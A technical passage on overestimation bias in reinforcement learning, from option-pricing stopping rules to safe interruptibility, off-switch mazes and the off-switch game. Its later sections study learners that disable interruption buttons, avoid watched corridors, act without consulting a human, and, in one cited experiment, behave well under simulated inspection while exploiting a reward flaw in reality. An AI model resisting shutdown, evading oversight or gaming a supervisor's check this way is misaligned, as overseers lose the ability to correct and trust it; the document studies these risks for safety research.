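Simulation methods for pricing options make two errors in opposite directions. An imperfect stopping rule earns less than the best rule, which lowers the estimated price. Using the same paths to choose the rule and to value it raises the estimated price, because the rule tends to continue on the paths that happen to end well. This second error is called look-ahead bias. Broadie and Glasserman (1997) built one estimator that is too low on average and another that is too high, and used them to form a confidence interval for the true price. The method of Longstaff and Schwartz mixes both errors, so they partly offset each other.

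Woo and colleagues illustrate look-ahead bias with three simulated paths. They fit a line that predicts how much more an option holder would earn by waiting than by exercising. For the second path, the line predicts a gain of 1 from waiting, so the method waits. But that path's outcome was an unusually large gain of 4, which pulled the line up. When they refit the line without the second path, it predicts a loss of 2/3, so the method exercises.

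Their correction applies this test to every path. In their proof, the uncorrected method wrongly continues when the payoff lies between the corrected and the inflated continuation value. This is the condition given earlier for a wrong refusal. The method can also exercise too early, when a path's unusually bad outcome pulls the estimate down.

An inflated price isn't evidence that a rule waits too long. Woo and colleagues priced a call option on a basket of four shares that pay no dividends, with an interest rate of zero. Waiting until maturity is best in this problem, so a rule can lose money only by stopping too early. The table shows averages over 100 simulations of 40,000 paths each. The third column gives the price that the Longstaff–Schwartz method reported, and the last gives what the same kind of rule earned when the team trained it on separate paths.

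| Strike | True price | Reported price | Earned with separate training paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 36.35 | 36.58 | 36.18 |
| 100 | 28.01 | 28.24 | 27.89 |
| 120 | 21.76 | 21.99 | 21.68 |
| 140 | 17.07 | 17.28 | 16.98 |

At a strike of 100, the reported price was 0.8% too high, while the rule earned 0.4% less than the true price. The rule was stopping too soon, but someone who saw only the reported price might conclude that it was stopping too late.

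A more flexible estimate can raise the reported value more than it improves the rule. Woo and colleagues also priced the right to cancel a complex interest-rate contract once a year. When they increased the number of regression terms from 28 to 66, the reported value rose from 9.45 to 9.53, but with separate training paths, the rule's earnings rose only from 9.38 to 9.40. In their experiments, look-ahead bias was roughly proportional to the number of regression terms divided by the number of paths.

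#### Putting the estimate into the target

Herrera and colleagues compared the Longstaff–Schwartz method with fitted Q-iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that uses the continuation estimate in the target. They trained each method on half of the simulated paths and measured its earnings on the other half, so the results show how good each stopping rule was without look-ahead bias.

Fitted Q-iteration did well when waiting until maturity was best. It earned 53.18 from a call option on the best of 50 shares, each starting at 100 and paying no dividends. The reference price was 53.28, and the Longstaff–Schwartz method earned 52.56.

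Fitted Q-iteration earned less than the Longstaff–Schwartz method on one set of problems in which early exercise could be profitable. The shares paid dividends, and their volatility varied at random. With five shares, fitted Q-iteration earned 4.37 and Longstaff–Schwartz earned 4.88. With ten, they earned 6.63 and 7.19.

Overestimating the value of continuing would produce this pattern, because the error does no harm when waiting is right. But Herrera and colleagues did not report what caused the shortfall, or whether the rule exercised too late. Other results fit the explanation less well. With 50 shares of the same kind, fitted Q-iteration was ahead by 13.72 to 11.68. With constant volatility and the same dividends, its shortfall was only about 2% for five shares and 0.4% for ten. Fitted Q-iteration also uses one function for all dates, while the Longstaff–Schwartz method fits a new one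 for each date. That single function may have fit this problem poorly, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

#### Deep Q-learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping with Application in Financial Engineering*, Fathan and Delage (2021) trained neural networks to decide each day for 38 days whether to exercise a simulated put option. Their Double DQN learner used the payoff alone as the target for stopping and a bootstrapped target for continuing.

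With a starting share price of 1, Double DQN earned 0.0282, the same as always waiting until the last day. The best rule, which is computable for this problem, earned 0.0283. The test could therefore hardly detect a reluctance to stop, since a learner that never exercised early would lose less than 1%. It was much better at detecting stopping too early, because always exercising on the first day earned only 0.0168.

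Fathan and Delage also tested Double DQN on real share prices from the S&P 500 index. It earned 0.0285, about 5% more than the 0.0271 from always waiting, so it must have exercised early in at least some cases and gained overall by doing so. Because the best possible rule for real prices is unknown, the result doesn't show whether the learner still waited too long in other cases.

Ery and Michel used deep Q-learning without the Double DQN correction on energy contracts that the holder can exercise twice. They calculated lower and upper bounds on the best possible value. The lower bound is what the learned rule earned on fresh price paths. The upper bound is what a holder who knew future prices could earn, minus a penalty that offsets the advantage of knowing them.

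For a contract on three assets with ten time steps, the lower and upper bounds were 2.72 and 2.93. For 50 assets and twenty steps, they were 7.08 and 8.76. Apart from sampling error, the learned rules therefore fell short of the best possible value by at most 7% and 19%. The true shortfalls could be smaller, since the upper bounds may be too high. The bounds also don't show whether the learner exercised too early or too late.

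A contract that can be exercised twice involves two kinds of stopping decision. After the first exercise, the holder can still exercise once more, so the value of exercising includes an estimate of the future. An overestimate that affects both exercising and waiting then partly cancels. The full error counts against stopping only at the second exercise, which ends the episode.

### Errors that leave the choice unchanged

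Overestimation changes a greedy learner's decision only if it exceeds the true gap between stopping and continuing. If the docking reward in the warehouse were 20, sorting one more box first would be worth 18.6. The robot would still dock unless it overestimated sorting by more than 1.4. A small error can therefore change the decision when the two values are close, even though a larger one could be harmless when stopping is clearly best.

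This protection disappears when the learner chooses at random with probabilities that depend on its estimates. Dong (2022), in *Randomized Optimal Stopping Problem in Continuous Time and Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, derived a rule of this kind for a put option that the holder can exercise at any time. The learner stops at a rate of

exp(−(V − g)/λ)

where V is the estimated value of the option, g is the payoff from exercising now, and λ sets how random the choice is. If V is too high by b, the stopping rate is multiplied by exp(−b/λ). An overestimate equal to λ thus cuts the rate by 63%, and even a tiny one delays stopping slightly on average. A larger λ makes the rule less sensitive to such errors, but Dong shows that it also takes the learned policy further from the best one.

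Random stopping rules can still be accurate if the estimates behind them are accurate. In *Learning to Optimally Stop Diffusion Processes, with Financial Applications* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the learner in effect tosses a biased coin at each moment to decide whether to exercise a put option. Dai and colleagues report that their algorithms learned the option's value and the boundary between waiting and exercising with high accuracy.

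#### Shared weights

When one neural network estimates the values of both continuing and stopping, it may overestimate stopping too. The bias against stopping is then the difference between the two errors. If the network overestimates continuing by 3 and stopping by 2, the bias against stopping is 1.

Such spillover is likely in a "dueling" network, a design that Fathan and Delage tried but left out of their final versions. The network estimates one value for the state and a separate adjustment for each action, then combines them. Training that raises the value of continuing also raises the state's value, and with it the value of stopping. In the common version of this design, the network subtracts the average adjustment. If training could change the state value and the two adjustments freely, each increase in the value of continuing would raise the value of stopping by a third as much. (This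 is a calculation from the design, not a measured result.)

The exact target for stopping moves the estimated value of stopping back towards the truth, but only when the training data include stops. How much of the error cancels therefore depends partly on how the learner explores. Suppose it acts at random 10% of the time and half of its random actions are stops. Random actions alone would then end about 86% of 38-day episodes before the last day. Fathan and Delage noticed this tendency to stop early, so in exploratory episodes they picked the stopping day at random, with every day equally likely. The learner then saw the results of both early and late stops.

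### Underestimation and stopping too early

Methods that correct overestimation can push values below the truth, and this has the opposite effect on stopping. If the learner undervalues continuing by U, it wrongly stops when

C − U < S < C

Suppose every target for sorting in the locked warehouse is too low by 0.2. The estimated value of sorting forever then settles at (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 4 instead of 6. The robot docks for any reward above 4, and if the docking reward is 4.5, it gives up 1.5 by stopping. A robot with a pessimistic critic is therefore easier to stop, but it may abandon tasks that are worth finishing.

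TD3's design allows some underestimation because actors tend to avoid undervalued actions. But when those actions continue the episode, avoiding them means stopping. Stopping wrongly can also be hard to unlearn, because the learner gets no information about what it missed unless exploration sometimes makes it continue. A learner that wrongly continues keeps receiving rewards, and can learn from them that continuing is worth less than it estimated.

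Even unbiased noise can cause early stopping when there are many chances to stop. Suppose an option holder should wait through nine dates until maturity and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly exercising at each one. The chance of stopping too early is 37%. To wait several dates too long, the holder would have to wrongly decide to wait on each of them.

Herrera and colleagues give an extreme example, a call option on the best of 100 shares, each starting at 80 and paying no dividends. The Longstaff–Schwartz method earned 24.14, about 16% less than the reference price of 28.86. Since waiting until maturity is best for this option, the loss must have come from exercising too early. The method fitted a regression with more than 5,000 terms to 10,000 paths at each date, so its estimates were probably very noisy. Fitted Q-iteration, which pools the data from all dates, earned 28.48.

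Whether errors delay or hasten stopping therefore depends on their average and on whether they persist from one decision to the next. The Longstaff–Schwartz method fits a new regression for each date, so each date brings a new chance of a low estimate of the value of continuing, and one such estimate is enough to end the episode. The roulette player faces the same state and the same inflated estimates on every spin, so the same error keeps it betting.

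## When a human overrides the learner's actions

When a human overrides a learner's action, the episode continues. Unlike a learner that chooses whether to stop, this one can't refuse, but it still learns from what follows. It may learn to avoid places where humans intervene, or to disable whatever lets them do so. Orseau and Armstrong worked out when this happens for learners whose value estimates converge to the true values. Their analysis also helps show what effects overestimation can and can't have before the estimates converge.

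### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the learner's own policy, so that it doesn't count as part of the task. They start with a base policy π, which the learner would follow if left alone, and add three things. A function I(s) between 0 and 1 specifies whether state s calls for an interruption. A second policy, π_INT, takes over during the interruption. A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often this happens. The learner then chooses action a in state s with probability

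INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a | s)

For the warehouse robot, I(s) could be 1 whenever it is outside in the rain, and π_INT could be "come inside". If θ is 0.9, the robot comes inside 90% of the time and otherwise follows its base policy.

θ is not the probability that a human presses the button. It is the probability that the learner obeys once somebody has pressed it, and it belongs to the learner's design. It must start below 1, because a learner that always obeyed in some state would never discover what its own actions do there. It must also rise towards 1, or the button would never become reliable.

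A base policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, there is a sequence of θ rising to 1 under which the value of the base policy approaches that of the best possible policy as the learner runs with interruptions. Both values are calculated at each moment from the situation the learner has reached, assuming that nobody will interrupt it again. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. Interruptions may therefore distort what the learner does early on, as long as the distortion eventually disappears.

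The definition assumes that the operator has chosen the right reward for the task. It also covers only unexpected interruptions. If the operator shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down its boxes beforehand, but Orseau and Armstrong leave that problem open.

### Why maximizing reward fails the test

A learner that correctly takes interruptions into account is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the learner to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the learner there in the first state. In the second state, action a also gives 1, but an interruption forces the learner to take action b, which gives 0.

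Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now suppose that the learner is interrupted at least half the time in the second state. Going there is worth less than 1.75, made up as follows:

- 1 for the first step
- at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second step
- at most 0.5 for all later steps, even if there are no more interruptions

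Since 1.8 is more than 1.75, the learner that earns the most reward stays in the first state, where the operator never interrupts it again. If the operator stopped interrupting altogether, the learner would still stay there and would earn 0.2 less than the best policy.

### Why Q-learning passes

Q-learning learns that a is better. Its target for a in the first state is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the future term uses the highest value in the second state, regardless of what a human will do there. When the human forces b, the learner updates only its value for b.

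The proof relies on the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning. It assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and suitably shrinking step sizes. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its own random exploration gradually falls to zero. Q-learning's values then converge to the optimal values, regardless of which policy produced the data. Since the base policy increasingly picks the action with the highest value, it becomes optimal too.

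It is hard for a learner to keep exploring enough as its exploration rate falls and it obeys more interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules for θ that work: 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state, and 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. By these formulas, with c = 1, a learner would still ignore 1% of interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state on the first schedule, and about 7% after a million steps on the second. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the schedules are this slow to guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so faster ones may be enough in practice.

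Langlois and Everitt extended the result to any rule for changing a learner's actions, including rules that depend on the whole policy. When Q-learning explores enough to converge, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions.

### Why Sarsa fails, and how to repair it

Sarsa's target uses the value of the action that comes next, even if a human imposed it. As its exploration fades, the average future term for a next state s′ becomes

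γ [ θ I(s′) × value of the human's action + (1 − θ I(s′)) × max Q(s′, ·) ]

The first part makes the learner's values depend on the interruption. In the two-state example, Sarsa's value for *a* therefore settles below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first state.

The repair, called Safe Sarsa, changes only the target the learner uses after an interruption. The learner samples an action from its own policy and uses that action's value in the target, rather than the value of the action the human made it take. With this change, its values converge to those of Q-learning.

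An algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its target includes their effect. Leike and colleagues had attributed the contrast between algorithms to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt's "virtual" Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

### Where overestimation enters

The guarantee for Q-learning depends on convergence, and overestimation is an error in values that have not converged. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes the guarantee as specific to certain algorithms and asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit. That limit can be distant. The roulette player's step sizes satisfied the convergence theorem, yet with one of them the player would need about 10^32 trials to learn to walk away. A learner that uses a neural network may never converge.

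However, part of the protection applies from the first update. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule "neutral" if interruptions don't affect an update given the learner's current values, the state and the action taken. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. Neutrality doesn't require the current values to be correct, so an inflated Q-learning target is inflated by the same amount whether or not a human is about to intervene.

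Overestimation can still lead a Q-learner to the wrong action, and the mistake may look like avoidance of oversight. In the two-state example, the correct values in the first state are 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so maximization bias is substantial there. In the second state they are 2 and 1, so the bias is small. Suppose that every estimate is off by up to 1 either way, with errors spread evenly. The average target is then about 2.02 for a, which leads to the second state, and 2.04 for b, which leads back to the first. The learner comes to favour b and stays away from the state where humans interrupt it. But it would do the same if nobody ever interrupted it, because interruptions play no part in the calculation. (The example is Orseau and Armstrong's, but the errors and the resulting targets are illustrative.)

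Neutrality also leaves one indirect route open. Interruptions change which actions the learner gets to try, and so how noisy each estimate is.

#### What a learner would pay to avoid an override

With Sarsa, overestimation can make an override seem to reduce value more than it does. Suppose the warehouse robot is outside, where carrying boxes is worth 10. Half the time, a guard makes it come inside on the next step and then leaves it alone, which is worth 8.1. The robot loses 1.9 when this happens, or 0.95 on average, so a switch that disables the guard's remote control is worth 0.95 to it.

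If using the switch lowers the robot's reward by 1.2, a robot with correct values leaves it alone, because the switch is worth only 0.95. If the robot overestimates carrying by 1 but values coming inside correctly, the switch appears to be worth 1.45, so the robot uses it, for a net loss of 0.25. If it overestimates both options by 1, the switch appears to be worth 0.95 again and the robot leaves it alone.

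The episode continues whether or not the human overrides the learner, so errors in the values of later states often cancel. The remaining error comes from the present state, for instance when a robot has many equally good ways to carry boxes and picks the one with the highest estimate.

For a Q-learner, being outside is worth 10 with or without the guard. If it overestimates this value as 15, it does so in both cases, so the switch is still worth nothing.

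Overestimation can drive a Sarsa learner away from supervision, but it can also attract the robot to the yard, because it inflates the yard's value on the occasions when the guard does not intervene. It increases the apparent benefit of being in the yard with the guard disabled.

#### When the interruption ends the episode

Q-learning loses its protection if the interruption ends the episode, because the target for the preceding action then includes only the immediate reward. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the results of Orseau and Armstrong and of Langlois and Everitt involve forced actions and do not include a shutdown state.

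Suppose a robot can take a watched corridor, where a human ends the episode 10% of the time, or an unwatched one. Both lead to a state worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The watched corridor is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the unwatched one is worth 9, so the robot should give up at most 0.9 in reward on a detour to the unwatched one. If it overestimates the state's value by 5, the corridors appear to be worth 12.15 and 13.5, and it will give up as much as 1.35. In general, if the human interrupts with probability p and the state is worth V, the robot should give up at most pγV, and overestimating V by b raises this limit to pγ(V + b).

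The same mechanism makes a learner refuse an action that ends the episode, but here it makes the learner avoid a person. The learner has a reason to avoid the watched corridor even when its values are correct, and overestimation increases how much it will give up to do so.

#### A remedy that lets interruptions in

One way to reduce overestimation weakens Q-learning's indifference to overrides. A multi-step target adds up the rewards from several actual steps before it uses an estimate:

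r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q

This example uses three steps. Meng (2020), in *The Effect of Multi-step Methods on Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such targets as a remedy for overestimation in DDPG, and reported final performance comparable to TD3's. If each maximum is too high by m, the accumulated error can reach 9m with one-step targets and γ = 0.9, but only about 2.7m with three-step targets. (This is a calculation that assumes the same m in every state.)

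However, the rewards in the target come from whatever happened, including any actions a human imposed. Suppose the robot goes out, a human makes it come in, and it goes out again. The three-step target for the first action is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, whereas the one-step target would be 9. Episodes like this lower the value the robot learns for going out.

### Two questions about any learner

Overestimation can make an interruption look worse than it is only if the learner's values include the interruption's effect and are inflated by maximization bias. The table shows whether several learners meet each condition.

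| Learner and type of interruption | Do its values include the interruption? | Do they carry maximization bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with one-step targets, override | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa with little exploration, override | No | Yes |
| Q-learning with three-step targets, override | Partly | Yes, but less |
| Q-learning, interruption ends the episode | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa with little exploration, override | Yes | Yes, when it chooses the next action itself |
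| A2C, either type | Yes | Little, since its target contains no maximum |

Sarsa carries the bias because, with little exploration, its own next action is nearly always the one with the highest estimate.

A2C is an actor-critic method that learns from its own recent behaviour. Its critic estimates the value of that behaviour, including the effects of interruptions. A2C trains the actor largely on the rewards that followed its actions, so the actor has less opportunity to exploit the critic's errors than in DDPG.

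The first answer can also depend on which action's value the software updates. Q-learning ignores an override only if it updates the value of the action that was actually performed. Suppose the robot chooses to carry a box and a human makes it come in. If the software credits the outcome to carrying, the override changes the learner's value for carrying, because the target is 8.1 when it should be 10.

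If both answers are "yes", the error is possible, but its size depends on other factors. Even then, overestimation may not be the reason such a learner resists interruption, because resisting may also earn more reward according to correct value estimates.

### The off-switch gridworld

The best-known experiment on interruption in deep reinforcement learning is the off-switch maze of Leike and colleagues. A mechanism in a narrow corridor holds the learner in place half the time, unless the learner first takes a detour to press a button.

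The researchers trained A2C and Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements. Each learner had a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. They ran 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter, mainly because A2C's training was unstable. Dropping these runs may have made A2C's behaviour look more consistent than it was, since runs that failed to learn to use the button would probably have earned less reward and so been more likely to be excluded.

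A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as theory predicts for Q-learning under override. At first, the software credited the outcome of an interruption to the action Rainbow had proposed, moving left through the corridor. The team had to change the software to credit the action the mechanism imposed, moving up into a wall.

The difference fits the first column of the table, but the experiment shows little about overestimation. Rainbow's one-step target excluded the interruption, so even severe overestimation would not have given it an incentive to press the button. Rainbow also used the Double DQN update, which reduces maximization bias, and its values could not exceed 50, the reward at the goal. On a direct route of about ten steps, the correct discounted value at the start is about 36, so Rainbow could not have overestimated it by more than about 14. The team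 compared rewards and safety scores but did not check the learners' value estimates against the true values.

Limiting the values a learner can estimate can make it underestimate returns, as happened in the Atari experiments of *Rainbow* (2017). Values could range only from −10 to 10, and true returns were often higher. Removing the Double DQN update made little difference to the median score, and the researchers suggested that the limit was already counteracting overestimation.

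Rainbow normally uses three-step targets, but Leike and colleagues switched to one-step targets because the longer ones made it behave partly like an on-policy learner. They had noticed this in another maze, where drinking a flask of whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the learner's later moves random. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Standard Rainbow might therefore have responded differently to the off switch.

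A2C and Rainbow differ in too many ways to isolate why they behave differently. The whisky maze allows a cleaner comparison, because the team also ran Rainbow there with a Sarsa update. The Sarsa version avoided the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it. It is useful for a learner to ignore changes to its actions when a human makes them for safety, but harmful when the changes result from damage the learner could have avoided.

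### Later experiments

The closest later work varies the update rule. Langlois and Everitt trained four learners, with values or policies stored in tables, on a slightly modified off-switch maze. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy that earns the most reward, disabled it. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa sometimes alternated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, probably because the step size was fixed at 0.1. Langlois and Everitt had fixed it because shrinking step sizes were extremely slow to propagate the lower return from being held in place. The experiment confirms that what goes into the update target matters, but it did not measure overestimation.

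In another test of oversight, the supervisor checks the learner's policy in a simulation. The learner can do a task in reality or in the simulation, and in both it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor forces it to abort whenever it acts in reality, and the learner loses 3 points each time.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flawed reward in reality, and the supervisor caught them. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned it the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignored oversight, arguably preferable because their behaviour exposed the flaw.

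Q-learning learns to resist interruption when interruptions are part of the environment it trains in. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learner in a small grid where it earned 10 points per step at a work station and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes pressed a button and drove the learner away from the station by remote control. When the interruptions began only after training, the learner never disabled the button and earned 5,655 points per trial. When they happened during training, it went out of its way to disable the button and earned 9,945. Overestimation isn't needed to explain this, because disabling the button actually earned more reward.

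In an informal test, Richard Möhn trained Q-learning and a version of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them by ending the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With interruptions, Q-learning's average position shifted from 0.07 to 0.16 units left of centre, and Sarsa's from 0.06 to 0.12. Learners that avoid interruption would be expected to shift left, but Möhn considered the results inconclusive and did not compare the learned values with true ones.

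Interrupting one learner can also affect what another learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes over the front car and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore learn to keep Adam from braking by following too closely. Adam's interventions are part of the environment for Bob's car, so even Q-learning can learn to prevent them. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners can be made safe if they can detect when others are interrupted and discard the affected experience. They do not examine how overestimation would change the cars' behaviour.

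In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues changed the reward so that learners in gridworlds would have no preference between shorter and longer episodes. The learners came close to this while still performing their tasks nearly as well as possible. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied how a simulated drone behaves when it regains control after an override. The drone's policy relies on a memory of recent observations, and the override disrupts that memory and makes later collisions more likely. The best of their new designs reduced collisions after interruptions by 74%. Neither group tested whether inflated values change a learner's response to interruption.

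No published experiment appears to have varied how much a learner overestimates value and measured how it responds to being interrupted. A direct test would need a learner whose value estimates account for interruptions, such as a deep Q-learning agent trained with interruptions that end the episode. Researchers could train it with and without a correction for overestimation, and compare its estimates with the rewards it earns.

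Experiments would also need to penalize resistance more heavily. In the original off-switch maze, pressing the button that disables the interruption mechanism gains about 70 points for a detour of a few steps, so a learner whose value estimates account for interruption should press it even if those estimates are correct. If the penalty for pressing the button were slightly larger than the gain, only a learner that overestimated the loss from interruption would have a reason to press it.

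## Deferring to a human who holds an off switch

A human can override a learner without its cooperation, but some systems choose whether to consult a human before they act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a robot gains by consulting in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot starts with a belief about how good an action is, rather than learning values by trial and error. They did not study overestimation, so the figures below for inflated beliefs are unpublished calculations from their model.

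### The value of asking

The robot has one action in mind, worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

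The robot's aim is to maximize the human's utility, so the two never disagree about payoffs. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, asking is therefore worth an extra

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's gain from deferring to the human is never negative, because the human can choose differently in good and bad cases, while a robot that doesn't defer has to make one choice for both.

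Suppose the warehouse robot is deciding whether to carry boxes across a wet yard. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −10, because rain may ruin the boxes. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6. Asking first has an expected value of 8, because the human stops the robot in the bad case.

If the robot overestimates both outcomes by 3, acting seems worth 9 and asking 10.4, so the benefit of asking falls from 2 to 1.4. If it overestimates them by 10 or more, neither outcome looks bad, and asking seems no better or worse than acting. With a rational human, overestimation alone can reduce the robot's incentive to defer but not reverse it. If the action looks bad on average, overestimation strengthens the incentive, because the robot would otherwise switch itself off.

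All this depends on how the robot interprets a veto. In the game, it assumes that a veto means the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot treated the human's decision as random, like a lightning strike, asking could never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

A learner could also know from experience how often the human vetoes a proposal and still misjudge what the vetoes prevent. Suppose it knows that the human vetoes the one case in five that would turn out badly, but it overestimates both the good and the bad outcome by 15. It then values the bad outcome at 5, so acting seems worth 21 and asking only 20. The learner would therefore act without asking, even though the human makes no mistakes. In general, overestimating every outcome by b lowers the apparent benefit of asking by b times the probability of a veto, provided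 the learner's forecast of vetoes doesn't change.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the assumption on different grounds. An AI agent may not value learning, and if it does, it may not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences.

### How many mistakes the robot tolerates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

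Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Write G for E[max(U, 0)], the average gain from the good cases, and L for E[max(−U, 0)], the average loss from the bad ones. Acting at once is worth G − L. Asking is worth (1 − p)G − pL, because the human lets through most of the good actions and a few of the bad ones. Asking is better than acting when

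(1 − p)G − pL > G − L

which rearranges to

L/G > p/(1 − p)

If the action looks good on average and p is below one half, asking also beats switching off, so this is the only condition that matters.

In the wet yard, L/G is 2/8, and the robot tolerates a human error rate of up to 20%. If it overestimates both outcomes by 3, L/G becomes 1.4/10.4 and the limit falls to about 12%. If the human errs 15% of the time, asking has a true value of 6.5 and acting 6, but the overestimating robot acts, so overestimation reverses the choice here.

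If the robot's belief about an action's value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the human error rate it tolerates falls quickly as the mean rises. The limit is 50% at a mean of 0, about 7% at 1σ, and about 0.4% at 2σ. At 2σ, the robot sees only a 2% chance that the action is bad, so it would expect nearly all of an error-prone human's vetoes to stop something good.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a more general rule, in which the human may err at different rates on good and bad actions. (Their main theorem as printed has a slip in one probability, which its proof gets right.) Asking then beats acting when

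(share of bad actions vetoed) × L > (share of good actions vetoed) × G

At a mean of 1σ, a human who misses half of the bad actions is still worth asking if she vetoes fewer than 3.8% of the good ones, but a human who vetoes 10% of the good actions is not worth asking even if she catches every bad one.

#### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, because it makes the human as likely to misjudge a disaster as a trifle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. For a normal belief with mean μ, they proved that the benefit of asking is

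σ² × (average slope of the human's response to U) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the human's choices track U more closely, and the second is the loss corrections would cause if they came at random.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that in Wängberg and colleagues' model, a mistaken human deliberately picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues instead model a human who compares two options with noisy judgement, and a robot that learns her preferences from her choices. They confirmed that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

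With a human of this kind, overestimation does less damage. If the noise in her judgement is normally distributed, the robot defers as long as the noise has a standard deviation below 0.88σ when the robot's mean estimate is 1σ, and below 0.47σ when it is 2σ. Doubling the mean estimate roughly halves the tolerated noise, whereas it cut the tolerated fixed error rate by a factor of 17. Overestimation therefore matters less when people's mistakes fall on close calls than when they fall on important decisions.

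#### Asking at a cost

Even a human who never errs may not be worth asking if asking takes time or money. If the robot's belief about an action's value is normal, the benefit of consulting her is about 0.083σ at a mean of 1σ and 0.0085σ at 2σ. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.02σ, the robot asks in the first case and acts without asking in the second. Overestimating the mean by 1σ can therefore make the robot bypass her. Later models include such penalties. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), for example, has separate penalties for the robot's question and the human's oversight.

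### A human who can't see everything

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that the robot may do best by bypassing the human, even when the human is rational.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has received is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

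| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0. This earns the pair 1 on average. They earn 1.75 on average if the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

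The assistant is therefore sometimes right to bypass the human here, but overestimation can make it do so more often. If the assistant overestimated modern code by more than 5 on both versions, it would also run that code without asking, and the average payoff would fall to 0.5. An observer who sees an assistant run code without asking can't tell from that alone whether its values are inflated.

Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. A robot that knows everything the human knows doesn't need to ask, while a robot can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows.

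### The proposal that looked best

So far the robot has had only one action to propose. A real system usually compares several and proposes the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing this way makes the chosen option's estimate too high on average, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice.

The optimizer's curse is closely related to the maximization bias in update targets. Maximization bias is the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, while the optimizer's curse is the gap between that same estimate and the true value of the chosen option. The second gap is at least as large, because the chosen option may be worse than the best one. It is also the gap that matters for deference, because the human is asked about the chosen option.

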